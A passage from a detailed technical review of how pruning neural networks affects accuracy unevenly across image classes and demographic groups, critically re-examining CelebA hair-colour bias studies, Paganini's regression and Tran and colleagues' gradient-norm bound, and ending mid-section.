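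The slope measures whether the gaps that existed before pruning grew. If a network was weak on cats before pruning but fails on trucks afterward, its class accuracies can be much less equal even though the slope is negative. Good and colleagues write that variance isn't a clear indicator of whether differences in recall increase, but the variance of the class accuracies directly measures how much they differ. The random-pruning result shows that a large loss of accuracy can change the order of the classes, but not that the gaps between them stay the same.

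It is unclear why the slopes are negative rather than zero. A network damaged by pruning may assign low-confidence images to a few catch-all classes. If these tend to be classes that resemble many others, such as cat, accuracy on a class that was weak before pruning would rise even as overall accuracy fell.

These networks also performed unusually poorly for randomly sparse networks. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), randomly sparse versions of the much larger ResNet-18 kept between 91% and 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* reports that networks pruned at random before training can match dense ones. A network pruned before training can learn without the missing weights, while one pruned after training has to recover from losing them. Knowing the slopes for randomly sparse networks that work well would be useful.

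Carefully chosen weights can also work better for some classes than others, at least for a time. *HyperSparse Neural Networks* (2023) examined which CIFAR-10 images the strongest weights had learned to classify while training pushed the other weights towards zero. Early in this process, the strongest weights could classify images from only some of the classes.

### A pruning rule that discounts weight decay

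Good and colleagues also propose gradient pruning, a new way to choose which weights to remove. It scores a weight $\theta_i$ by $|\theta_i \nabla_i \mathcal{L}|$, where $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.

Networks are usually trained with weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that keeps the weights small. At the end of training, the penalty pulls an important weight towards zero about as hard as the data pull it the other way. The total gradient is then close to zero, so gradient pruning can remove the weight as if it were useless.

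The modified rule, Undecayed Pruning, leaves the penalty out of the estimate and removes the weights with the lowest

$$\bigl|-\theta_i \nabla_i \mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\theta_i^2\bigr|$$

If the gradient is exactly zero, only $\varepsilon\theta_i^2$ remains, and the rule ranks weights by size, as magnitude pruning does. This may partly explain why magnitude pruning works so well despite being crude.

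At 98% sparsity, the slope on CIFAR-10 was 1.55 with the new rule, 1.79 with magnitude pruning and 1.91 with gradient pruning. But the new rule also kept more accuracy, at 81.8% compared with 78.7% for magnitude pruning and 78.5% for gradient pruning. Interpolating between the magnitude-pruning results also gives a slope of 1.55 at 81.8% accuracy. At the accuracy the new rule reached with 95% sparsity, the same method gives 1.15, and the rule's actual slope was 1.16. The rule therefore seems to make classes more equal only by making fewer errors overall. That is still a benefit, though the researchers call the improvement minor.

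### A regression on nearly a million class accuracies

In an earlier and larger study, *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) looked for the characteristics of classes that pruning harms. Paganini trained four network designs on eight image datasets, most of them handwritten characters or small photographs, and pruned each network over 20 rounds using one of seven methods. Each round removed a fifth of the remaining weights. This produced 120,906 models and 949,298 class accuracies.

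Paganini fitted a linear regression that predicts a class's accuracy after pruning from its accuracy before pruning, the sparsity, the pruning method and other factors. These included the class's share of the training data and its average image entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. With the other factors held constant, a class with one percentage point more of the training data was about 1.2 points more accurate after pruning, and a class with one more bit of entropy was 2.4 points less accurate.

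Paganini concludes that pruning reduces accuracy most for rare and complex classes. The regression supports part of this conclusion, since it compares classes with the same initial accuracy. But it has no term that combines sparsity with class size or entropy, so it can't show that these disadvantages grow as pruning continues. Entropy is also a rough measure of complexity, because even an image of random specks has high entropy. Many of the observations come from the same network at different stages of pruning, so their huge number makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

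The regression includes an interaction between sparsity and initial accuracy, and its coefficient is negative. A class's initial lead in percentage points therefore matters less as sparsity increases, which is the opposite of what Good and colleagues found with magnitude pruning. This is probably because Paganini pooled all the pruning methods, including random ones, and pruned up to about 99% of the weights. In many of those networks, the classes probably no longer had their original order of accuracy.

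A smaller experiment in the same paper measured accuracy for individual writers using QMNIST, a version of MNIST that records who wrote each digit. Paganini pruned a LeNet to about 800 weights, and its average accuracy fell from 97% to 78%. The loss was similar for the three groups of writers, who were either high school students or employees of the US standards institute. But in one run, accuracy on writer 469's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. This was the most striking case among many writers, but the fall is too large to be sampling error.

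Slanted handwriting was part of the problem. Before pruning, accuracy depended only slightly on how far a writer's digits tilted. After pruning, the relationship was 3 to 30 times as steep, depending on the group. Few datasets record handwriting style, so comparing classes or recorded groups would usually not reveal this.

Paganini also suggests a way to choose between pruned networks. The engineer sets a minimum accuracy, plots the remaining candidates by sparsity and by the gap between their best and worst classes, and discards any candidate that another one beats on both. In an example with AlexNet on MNIST, the minimum was 98%. With ten classes of equal size, this guarantees at least 80% accuracy on the worst class. The minimum also limits how far a network can narrow the gap by losing accuracy on its best classes. The engineer still has to decide how much sparsity to give up for a smaller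 gap.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the slope analysis independently, but two later studies are relevant to it. *Balancing Act* (2023) proposes measuring instead how much more accuracy each group loses than the network as a whole. By that measure, the two-class example above shows no disparity, because both classes lost 20 points.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, on ImageNet. Zhang also gave an unpruned network the same further training, a control that Good and colleagues lacked. This training alone lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%. At 70% sparsity, accuracy after retraining stayed within a few points of the original. At 90%, per-class accuracy averaged about 20 points lower than in the control.

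Zhang also pruned a network to 70% sparsity without retraining it, and accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Before pruning, Zhang had identified a small set of the network's internal units that was enough to reproduce its decisions about alligators. Restoring the pruned weights between those units brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, such repairs undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the network gave to the right class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

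Classes that relied on more units before pruning tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, even after further training. The correlation was about 0.4, and some of it remained when Zhang controlled for initial accuracy and the number of training images, so a class's difficulty before pruning predicts only part of the accuracy it loses.

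## Hair-colour classifiers and two studies that disagree

When the examples are photographs of people, pruning can reduce accuracy more for some groups of people, as well as for some classes. Two studies tested for this with the same network design, ResNet-18, and the same dataset of celebrity faces, CelebA, but reached different conclusions. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, found that compression amplified bias at every level they tried. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, removed 90% to 95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still calls the effect of compression on bias an open question.

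### Who gets the extra errors

Hooker and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair. Each network trained for 10,000 steps of 256 photographs, about 16 passes through the training set. They pruned as in the ImageNet study, this time to between 30% and 99% sparsity, and again trained 30 networks at each level. Accuracy was 94.7% without pruning, 94.1% at 90% sparsity, 93.4% at 95% and 91.0% at 99%.

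Their main example concerns false positives, here people without blond hair who are classified as blond. At 95% sparsity, the false positive rate rose by a relative 49.5% for men and 6.3% for everyone else. The researchers link this to the rarity of blond men, who appear in 0.85% of the training photographs, and conclude that pruning preserves overall performance by sacrificing performance on rare attributes.

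The appendix gives the error rates themselves, and *ExMap* (2024) gives the number of test photographs in each group. Together they show where the extra errors fall. ("Women" here means everyone without CelebA's "male" label.)

| Group | Test photographs | Error rate, unpruned | Error rate, 95% sparsity | Rise in points | Relative rise | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.5 | 49.5% | 35 |
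| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.3 | 6.3% | 26 |
| Blond men | 180 | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.3 | 8.4% | 9 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.7 | 40.3% | 191 |

The 49.5% rise amounts to half a percentage point, or 35 photographs. It falls on *non-blond* men, who make up 41% of the training data, so the network isn't losing accuracy on a rare group. If anything, the rarity of blond men should make a network less likely to label any man blond, which fits the very low false positive rate before pruning.

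Nearly three-quarters of the extra errors are blond women whom the network no longer recognises as blond. Whether pruning hurt blond women more than blond men depends on the measure. The share of blonds missed rose more for women, both in percentage points and relative to the share missed before pruning. But the network had classified fewer blond men correctly to begin with, and it lost 14% of those correct answers, compared with 9.5% for blond women. When missed blonds and non-blonds labelled blond are counted together, the error rate rose by almost the same proportion for men (24.5%) and women (24.7%), but by three times as many percentage points for women (1.8 against 0.6).

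The classifiers are far less accurate on blond men than on any other group, mostly because of errors the networks made before pruning. The unpruned networks misclassified about 113 of the 180 photographs of blond men, and pruning added nine or ten errors. That increase is uncertain because there are so few photographs and no published margin of error for the groups. A developer who wants the classifier to work for blond men has to fix the original network first.

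The evidence on age is more consistent. The error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2% for people labelled young and from 5.7% to 7.8% for everyone else. Older people also had larger increases in both false positives and missed blonds, in percentage points and in relative terms. Age explains most of the result for men. The false positive rate doubled for older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but barely moved for young men, from 0.81% to 0.86%. Based on the proportions of older and young men that these rates imply, about 32 of the 35 extra false positives among men were older men.

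Grey hair is a plausible reason. In *Compress and Compare*, Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) repeated the hair-colour experiment and looked at the photographs on which pruning changed the error rate most. These included photographs of people with silver hair and people whose headwear hid their hair.

### Bias amplification

Iofinova and colleagues measured something else. If 93% of blond people in the test photographs are women, but 96% of the people a network calls blond are women, the network has exaggerated a real correlation by three points. They call this bias amplification. For an attribute $A$, such as blond hair, and the group $I=1$ in which it is more common, it is

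$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{N(\hat A = 1,\ I = 1)}{N(\hat A = 1)} - \frac{N(A = 1,\ I = 1)}{N(A = 1)}$$

where $N$ counts test photographs and $\hat A$ is the network's prediction. They left out attributes with no significant correlation with the group, and combinations too rare to measure.

Applying this formula to the networks of Hooker and colleagues leads to the opposite conclusion from theirs. Their unpruned networks classified about 2,546 people as blond, of whom 2,409, or 94.6%, were women. The true share is 93.2%, so bias amplification was 1.4 percentage points. At 95% sparsity, the networks classified about 2,407 people as blond, of whom 93.2% were women, so bias amplification was roughly zero.

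This is hardly an improvement for men. The pruned networks recognised about 58 blond men, down from 67, and wrongly called 105 other men blond, up from 70. The formula counts the men the network calls blond, whether or not they are. A network that chose 2,480 women and 180 men at random and called them blond would have no bias amplification.

The measure is still useful for detecting a network that uses gender as a stand-in for hair colour, and its values can be averaged over many attributes. But a low value doesn't show that a classifier works well for both groups.

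### Forty attributes at once

In their main experiment, Iofinova and colleagues trained each network to predict all forty CelebA attributes together, using 100 passes through the photographs. They pruned the networks to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity, with five seeds per level. The bias amplification figures below compare men with women and are in percentage points.

| Weights removed | None | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
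|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90.4% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Mean bias amplification | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Blond hair | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Big nose | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Oval face | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 17.0 |

For blond hair, nothing changed up to 90% sparsity, and the rise at 95% was about as large as the variation between seeds. The average over all attributes had risen by 0.7 points at 95% sparsity, which the researchers treat as minor. But that is a relative increase of 42%, close to the 49.5% that Hooker and colleagues present as clear evidence of harm. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to use absolute or relative change.

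The pruned networks were also more accurate than the unpruned one. The unpruned network began to overfit after about 40 passes, and pruning may have limited this, although the researchers reduced overfitting by keeping the version that did best on separate validation photographs. Accuracy hides the change in bias even more here than in the earlier study. From no pruning to 99.5% sparsity, accuracy rose by 0.7 points while average bias amplification more than doubled.

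Bias amplification increased much more for some attributes than for others. For smiling, eyeglasses and lipstick, it stayed within about 0.3 points of zero at every sparsity. It grew most for oval faces, pointy noses and big noses. The researchers looked through the photographs and found that some of these attributes, such as pointy noses, are often hard for people to judge too.

Pruning also made uncertain answers more common. Iofinova and colleagues count an answer as uncertain if the network gives the attribute a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. For oval faces, the share of uncertain answers rose from 35% without pruning to 85% at 99.5% sparsity. For blond hair, it rose only from 8% to 13%. The average across all attributes doubled from 14% to 28%.

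A small example shows how uncertainty could amplify bias. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of women and men, and 40% of the women and 20% of the men have some attribute. The network can detect gender easily but the attribute only faintly. It gives half the women a probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.25, and half the men 0.35 and the other half 0.05. These probabilities are correct on average. But the network predicts the attribute only when the probability is above 0.5, so it predicts it only for women, even though a third of the people who have it are men. With clearer evidence, some men would get probabilities above 0.5 too.

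The example also shows how calibration can improve while bias gets worse, as happened in these networks. Between no pruning and 99.5% sparsity, the expected calibration error fell from 0.054 to 0.013, but the networks gave the less common answer less and less often. The number of faces they classified as oval fell from 84% of the number labelled oval to 52%.

Some of the apparent bias came from cropping. The people who labelled CelebA saw whole photographs, but researchers usually train on versions cropped to the face, in which a necktie may be out of view. The network then has to predict whether there is a necktie from the person's appearance. At 99.5% sparsity, bias amplification by age for neckties was 8.7 points on cropped photographs and 3.1 on uncropped ones.

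### What could explain the disagreement

Apart from the measure, the two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Hooker and colleagues | Iofinova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of weights to remove | The smallest in each layer, the same share from every layer | The smallest in the whole network |
| Passes through the training photographs | About 16 | 100 for forty attributes, 20 for one |
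| Passes after pruning ends | Fewer than 2 | 20 for forty attributes, 4 for one |
| Attributes learned together | 1 | 40, 2 or 1 |
| Networks per setting | 30, with group error rates averaged over 10 | 5 |

Iofinova and colleagues believe their pruned networks kept more accuracy because of the better pruning method and the longer training. This is reasonable, since removing the same share of weights from every layer can badly damage a layer that has few to spare. The same problem occurs in intrusion detectors. But they didn't train networks with layer-by-layer pruning or with the shorter schedule, so they can't tell how much each one matters.

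The researchers did compare networks trained on a single attribute with networks trained on all forty. Before pruning, the single-attribute networks had much higher bias amplification between men and women, at 15 points against 4 for oval faces and 11 against 3 for big noses. Pruning hardly changed the bias of the single-attribute networks but raised that of the others, and by 99.5% sparsity the two kinds were about equally biased. The researchers suggest that learning many attributes gives a network a richer description of each face, and that extreme pruning removes this advantage.

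However, the networks that learned forty attributes also trained for five times as long, so the number of attributes may not be the whole cause. In another test, the researchers trained networks on an attribute together with gender or age. Bias amplification was about the same as with the attribute alone, but these networks also trained for only 20 passes. Training on forty attributes for 20 passes would separate the effect of the number of attributes from that of longer training.

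Boggust and colleagues come closest to testing the pruning method, because they predicted only blond hair but removed the smallest weights across the whole network. At 99% sparsity, errors rose by 145.5% for men and 64.9% for women. Global pruning therefore doesn't prevent a large gap between the relative increases, at least at that extreme. However, if their unpruned network had error rates like those in the 2020 study, errors would again rise more for women in percentage points, by about 4.6 compared with 3.4 for men.

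The 2023 study's closest match to the 2020 study is a network trained for 20 passes to classify only blond hair. Pruning had little effect on that network's bias amplification. This doesn't contradict Hooker and colleagues, whose networks also show no increase in bias amplification. The two teams may have described similar behaviour differently. Publishing the first table's four error rates for globally pruned networks would show whether the networks behaved similarly.

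Neither result establishes a safe level of sparsity for other tasks. Iofinova and colleagues found similar trends in MobileNetV1, a smaller network for phones, but its bias rose substantially at 99% sparsity, and at 99.5% it was too inaccurate to analyse. On photographs of 182 wildlife species, many of them rare, macro-F1 was 50.1% both without pruning and at 90% sparsity, then fell to 48.2% at 95% and 43.7% at 98%. According to *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024), Stoychev and Gunes found in 2022 that compressing classifiers of facial expressions didn't always make them less fair, and that the effect on fairness differed between compression methods.

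### Auditing without group labels

All these comparisons need to know who is a man and who is young, which developers often don't. Hooker and colleagues propose looking for exemplars, as in the ImageNet study. They now call photographs whose majority label changes *modal* compression identified exemplars, and they add a *taxicab* score, which ranks every photograph by how many networks changed their answer:

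$$d_T = \sum_i |b_i - v_i|$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of unpruned networks that choose label $i$, and $v_i$ is the number of pruned networks that do. If 16 of 30 unpruned networks and 14 of 30 pruned ones label someone blond, the majority label changes, but the score is 4. If the number choosing blond falls from 30 to 17 after pruning, the majority label stays the same, but the score is 26. An auditor who has time to check 200 photographs can start with those that have the highest scores.

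Rare attributes made up a larger share of these exemplars than of the training data, so the method can direct an auditor to groups that nobody thought to label. The paper also stresses that exemplars are hard to classify, because the networks got only 40% to 53% of the modal ones right. As on ImageNet, though, these low figures follow largely from how exemplars are defined.

(The published counts are puzzling as well. A majority can be wrong on at most twice as many photographs as the average network, which limits the number of modal exemplars at 95% sparsity to about 4,750 in the test set. The paper lists 5,057, so they presumably come from a larger set of photographs.)

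The audit requires many trained networks of each kind and must be repeated for each level of sparsity. It also finds no exemplars among the training photographs if every network has learned them perfectly. Iofinova and colleagues found that most exemplars were photographs on which the unpruned network was already uncertain. A developer can therefore get a rough version of the list from one network before pruning it.

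### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy in the 2023 study is to move the probability threshold between "yes" and "no". For each attribute, Iofinova and colleagues chose the threshold at which the number of positive answers on the validation photographs was about right. They used the same threshold for everyone, so they didn't need to know anyone's gender or age. This lowered bias amplification at every sparsity and almost eliminated it up to 90% sparsity. In the example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, if the threshold were lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, the network would pick men as well.

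They also replaced the pruned network's answers with correct labels on the photographs the unpruned network was least certain about. Replacing the most uncertain 5% reduced average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, and replacing 10% reduced it by 35%. The 35% reduction would bring it from 4.0 points to about 2.6, still above the unpruned network's 1.7. The method suits a fixed collection of photographs that people can check in advance, but a camera that sees new faces would need a person or the unpruned network to supply the answers.

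Pruning can reduce bias if the method chooses which weights to remove with that aim. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, started from a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair. They left its weights unchanged and trained an on/off switch for each filter, weighting photographs by the rarity of their group so that a blond man counted about fifty times as much as a non-blond woman. The switches removed 68% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 89.7% on a test set where gender and hair colour were uncorrelated. When they replaced the gender labels with predictions from a briefly trained second network, accuracy still reached 87.5%.

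Most of the benefit probably comes from the weighting. In a test on handwritten digits with misleading background colours, the unpruned network was 88.9% accurate. Switches trained without weighting raised accuracy to 91.9%, and switches trained with weighting raised it to 96.0%. Ordinary magnitude pruning of the same network, without retraining, was never more accurate than the unpruned version.

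## Ethnicity classifiers and the gradient explanation

The two CelebA studies measured which groups pruning harms but didn't derive the answer from how networks learn. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to do so with a short piece of calculus in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. Other researchers now repeat their explanation as an established result. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), for example, credits them with showing that differences in gradient norms drive the effect. The calculus is mostly sound, but it only puts an upper bound on the harm to each group and doesn't predict the actual harm.

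### Five groups of faces

Tran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to sort UTKFace photographs into five ethnicity classes, then removed between 30% and 90% of the weights, smallest first. White people appear in 42% of the photographs, Black people in 19%, and Asian and Indian people in 15% each. The fifth class, "Others", covers 7% and includes Hispanic and Middle Eastern people.

Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on White faces barely changed and even rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy on Others started much lower and fell sharply. VGG-19 also became more unequal, both between ethnicities and between men and women. The researchers published these results as charts without error bars. (Their stated reason for leaving out error bars mentions the randomness of "private mechanisms", which this study doesn't use.)

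Ethnicity is both the group and the label here, so accuracy on White faces is the share of them that the network labels "White". A network that labelled every face "White" would score 100% on that group and zero on the other four. The pruned network's accuracy on White faces could therefore have risen because it gives the most common label, "White", more often, without recognising White faces any better. Counting how many photographs received each label would settle this, but the researchers report only accuracies.

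### The bound, step by step

Let $\theta^{*}$ be the network's weights after training and $\bar\theta$ the weights after pruning, with zeros for the removed ones. If $J(\theta; D_a)$ is the average loss on the photographs of group $a$, the group's *excessive loss* is

$$R(a) = J(\bar\theta; D_a) - J(\theta^{*}; D_a)$$

For example, if the loss rises from 0.9 to 1.4 for Others and from 0.2 to 0.3 for White faces, the excessive losses are 0.5 and 0.1. Tran and colleagues define unfairness as the largest difference in excessive loss between any two groups, which is 0.4 in this example.

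Write $\Delta = \bar\theta - \theta^{*}$ for the change in the weights. A second-order Taylor expansion around the trained weights gives

$$R(a) \approx \Delta^{\top} g_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_a\, \Delta$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient, which lists how steeply the group's loss changes with each weight, and $H_a$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change.

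Le Cun and colleagues could ignore the gradient term because it is close to zero over the whole training set, and *SwiftPrune* (2025), a pruning method for language models, still relies on this. But the gradient for a single group can be large even when the average over all groups is zero.

Two standard inequalities turn the expansion into a bound. The product $\Delta^{\top} g_a$ can't exceed the length of $\Delta$ times the length of $g_a$, known as the gradient norm. And the loss can't curve upwards more sharply along $\Delta$ than along its most curved direction, where the curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda(H_a)$. Therefore

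$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\|^2 + O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

Pruning changes the same weights for every group, so $\|\Delta\|$ is the same for all of them. The groups can differ only in gradient norm, largest eigenvalue and the remainder.

Both quantities are related to how well the network classifies a group. A photograph adds to the gradient in proportion to the network's error on it, so one that gets 99% probability for the right label adds very little. For the curvature, take a classifier with two classes, a raw score $z$, a probability $p$ calculated from that score, and a correct label $y$ of 0 or 1. Averaging over the group's photographs,

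$$\lambda(H_a) \le \operatorname{mean}\Bigl[\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|^2 + |p-y|\,\|\nabla^2 z\|\,\Bigr]$$

where $\|\nabla^2 z\|$ is the largest curvature of the score in absolute value. (The paper uses one symbol for the score and the probability, and omits the absolute value, which the proof needs when $y$ is 1.)

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network assigns an answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.01 when it assigns 99%. All else being equal, a photograph on the boundary between two answers therefore adds about 25 times as much to this term as one classified with 99% confidence. Rounding changes answers mainly where the top class scores only slightly higher than the next, for much the same reason.

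On UTKFace, groups with larger gradient norms also had larger eigenvalues, lower accuracy and photographs closer to the decision boundary. Because these properties vary together and there are only five groups, the comparison can't show which of them matters.

### Why a small group can have a large gradient

Suppose there are only two groups, which make up shares $s_a$ and $s_b$ of the training data. At a minimum of the overall loss, their weighted gradients cancel:

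$$s_a\, g_a + s_b\, g_b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|g_b\| = \frac{s_a}{s_b}\,\|g_a\|$$

If group $a$ has 90% of the photographs and group $b$ has 10%, the smaller group's gradient is nine times as long as the larger group's and points the opposite way. Changing the weights slightly could still help the small group a lot, but it would hurt the large group just as much in total.

Tran and colleagues state this result for any two groups in a dataset, but their proof assumes that the dataset contains only those two. With three groups, only the sum of all three weighted gradients has to be zero. For example, in a network with a single weight, groups with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% could have gradients of 3, −2 and −2. The weighted gradients cancel, since 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the largest group has the largest gradient.

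On UTKFace, the result can even be misleading about which group has the longest gradient. If everyone who isn't White is treated as one group, White people are the smaller group, and their gradient must be about a third longer than the combined group's. Each of the four other groups may still have a longer gradient than White people do, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged.

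A weaker statement holds for any number of groups. A group's share times its gradient norm can't exceed the sum of the same products for all the other groups. With the UTKFace shares, the gradient norm for White faces can be at most about 1.3 times the average for the rest, while the norm for the Others group can be up to 13 times the average for the rest. A small group can therefore have a very large gradient, but it need not.

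The researchers also tested the effect of group size directly by training ResNet-50 with up to 20 copies of each photograph from one group. Men started with a larger gradient norm than women, but with enough copies of their photographs, men had the smaller norm. The same happened with three of nine age groups. This is good evidence that group size affects the gradient, at least when the extra photographs are duplicates. The researchers don't report whether the duplicated groups then lost less accuracy to pruning, which would have tested the rest of the argument.

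(UTKFace has similar numbers of men and women, so at an exact minimum their gradient norms should have been nearly equal from the start. Training may have stopped short of the minimum, and weight decay also prevents the two gradients from cancelling exactly.)

Good and colleagues found that heavy pruning widened the gaps on balanced data. Group size can't explain that result, so any difference in gradients would have to come from how hard the classes are.

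### From a limit to a prediction

The bound is a sum of normally positive terms, so it can't explain a group that gains from pruning, as White faces seemed to. The expansion before the two inequalities can explain such a gain. With two groups, the gradients point in opposite directions, so to first order any change that harms the small group helps the large one.

But pruning could just as well move the weights the other way, in which case the small group gains and the large one loses. A large gradient norm makes a group more sensitive to pruning but doesn't determine whether pruning helps or harms it. The theory doesn't explain why removing the smallest weights should move the network in the direction that harms small groups.

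The bound is also very loose. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a random change to them is almost at right angles to any given gradient. The typical first-order effect of such a change on a group's loss is about one four-thousandth of the limit in the bound. Pruning isn't random, but how closely it lines up with each group's gradient could easily matter more than the gradients' lengths. If one group's gradient is twice as long as another's but pruning lines up with it only a third as closely, the other group has the larger first-order effect.

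There is some evidence that the effect on minority groups depends heavily on which parts of the network change. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that altering a very small set of "critical" neurons had a large effect on the classification of minority groups and almost none on that of the majority. The study identified these neurons by their large gradients or large weights, so ordinary magnitude pruning, which removes small weights, may well leave many of them in place.

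A Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and heavy pruning changes the weights a lot. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 30% of them changes the weight vector by about 12% of its length, and removing 90% changes it by about 75%. From 30% to 90%, the gradient term in the bound grows about 6-fold and the curvature term about 39-fold, while a remainder that grows with the cube of the change would increase about 240-fold. The omitted part of the loss could therefore outweigh the rest at the sparsities where pruning does the most damage.

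Tran and colleagues also derive a corollary that more pruning raises the upper limit on the excessive loss. The loss itself can still fall, especially if the network trains further after pruning, because that training also changes the remaining weights. A large gradient may even help a group recover. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* describes this for pruning during training. When the method temporarily removes neurons that represent a rare feature, the gradient for that feature grows, and the next training step strengthens those neurons.

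The argument is about removing some of the weights from a trained network, so it doesn't apply to the 90 networks that Alnemari and colleagues trained at their final size. It may not explain the main damage in every pruned network either. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) attributes most of the uneven damage in small intrusion detectors to a different and removable cause.

A more direct test of the explanation would take little compute. After pruning, researchers could calculate $\Delta^{\top} g_a$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H_a \Delta$ for each group, with their signs, and compare the sum with the actual change in the group's loss. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the time saved when a small language model drafts text for a large one to check. It proves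 both an upper and a lower limit on how many drafted words the large model accepts, which gives a much stronger prediction.

### Equalizing the losses of all groups

If unequal gradients and curvatures cause the harm, an obvious remedy is to train the network so that they are equal. Calculating them for every group at every step is slow, so Tran and colleagues use a simpler condition, which requires each group's average loss to match the overall loss:

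$$J(\theta; D_a) = J(\theta; D) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

The program adds a penalty for each group whose loss differs from the overall loss, and adjusts the weight of the penalty as training continues.

The researchers compared this simple version with the full version, which took more than ten times as long. They call the full version fairer, but their class accuracies only partly support this. On photographs of house numbers, the gap between the best and worst class was 13 percentage points with the full version and 20 with the simple one. Between men and women in UTKFace, the gap was 4.6 points with the full version and 2.3 with the simple one. Across nine age groups, both versions left a gap of more than 70 points, with accuracy on the worst group at 13% and 10%.

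Even equal losses don't guarantee equal accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every photograph of one group. It is 100% accurate on that group, with an average loss of 0.51. For another group, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 70% of the photographs and 0.23 on the rest. The average loss is again 0.51, but the accuracy is 70%.

The most detailed results come from a small network with two convolutional layers that predicted ethnicity. The groups here are age groups, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracies.

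| Weights removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no remedy | 54.6% | 54.5% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy, remedy before pruning | 53.9% | 55.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy, remedy after pruning | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy, remedy before and after | 52.5% | 54.1% | 50.8% | 48.4% |
| Gap in points, no remedy | 17.9 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Gap in points, remedy before pruning | 18.9 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 23.8 |
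| Gap in points, remedy after pruning | 17.2 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| Gap in points, remedy before and after | 17.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 7.3 |

At 90% sparsity, applying the remedy after pruning cut the gap from 13.4 points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of each age group, but the gap and overall accuracy set bounds on it. Without the remedy, the best group's accuracy was at least 55.9%, the overall average, and the worst group's was therefore at least 42.5%. With it, the worst group's accuracy was at most 47.2% and the best group's at most 52.2%. The lowest group accuracy thus rose by at most 4.7 points, and may have fallen, while the highest fell by at least 3.7, so at least part of the reduction in the gap came from lowering the highest accuracy.

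This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' general claim that the remedy reduces accuracy no more than ordinary pruning does. NC State (2022), one researcher's university, went further, saying that the technique essentially restored a pruned network to its pre-pruning accuracy. The table has no unpruned network for comparison, but 47.2% is well below the result for any untreated network in it.

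Without the remedy, the gap shrank from 17.9 points to 13.4 as pruning increased, and accuracy rose slightly. This counts against the idea that pruning generally increases inequality between groups of people. It doesn't refute the ResNet-18 result, since pruning could widen the gaps between ethnicities while narrowing those between age groups. Random variation between runs might explain a few points of this change, but if so, it could also explain the remedy's small effects at 30% to 70% sparsity.

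The row for the remedy before pruning is the most relevant to the theory, because the gradients and curvatures in the bound are those of the unpruned network. If they caused the harm, equalizing the groups before pruning should reduce it. In this table, applying the remedy before pruning widened the gap at every sparsity level, and at 90% sparsity the gap was 10 points larger than with no remedy. The remedy's success after pruning is little evidence for the gradient explanation, because it then trains the pruned network directly for equal losses and could narrow the gaps whatever had caused them.

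The remedy did better in the researchers' charts for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. It narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, whether they applied it before or after pruning, though it often worked better after. But the effect was sometimes small. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were all between roughly 29 and 33 points, with or without the remedy.

### Photographs the network has already seen

*Balancing Act* repeated the UTKFace ethnicity test with MobileNetV2 and five seeds. Its researchers pruned the network gradually, trained it further, and published the accuracy of every group on both training photographs and new ones:

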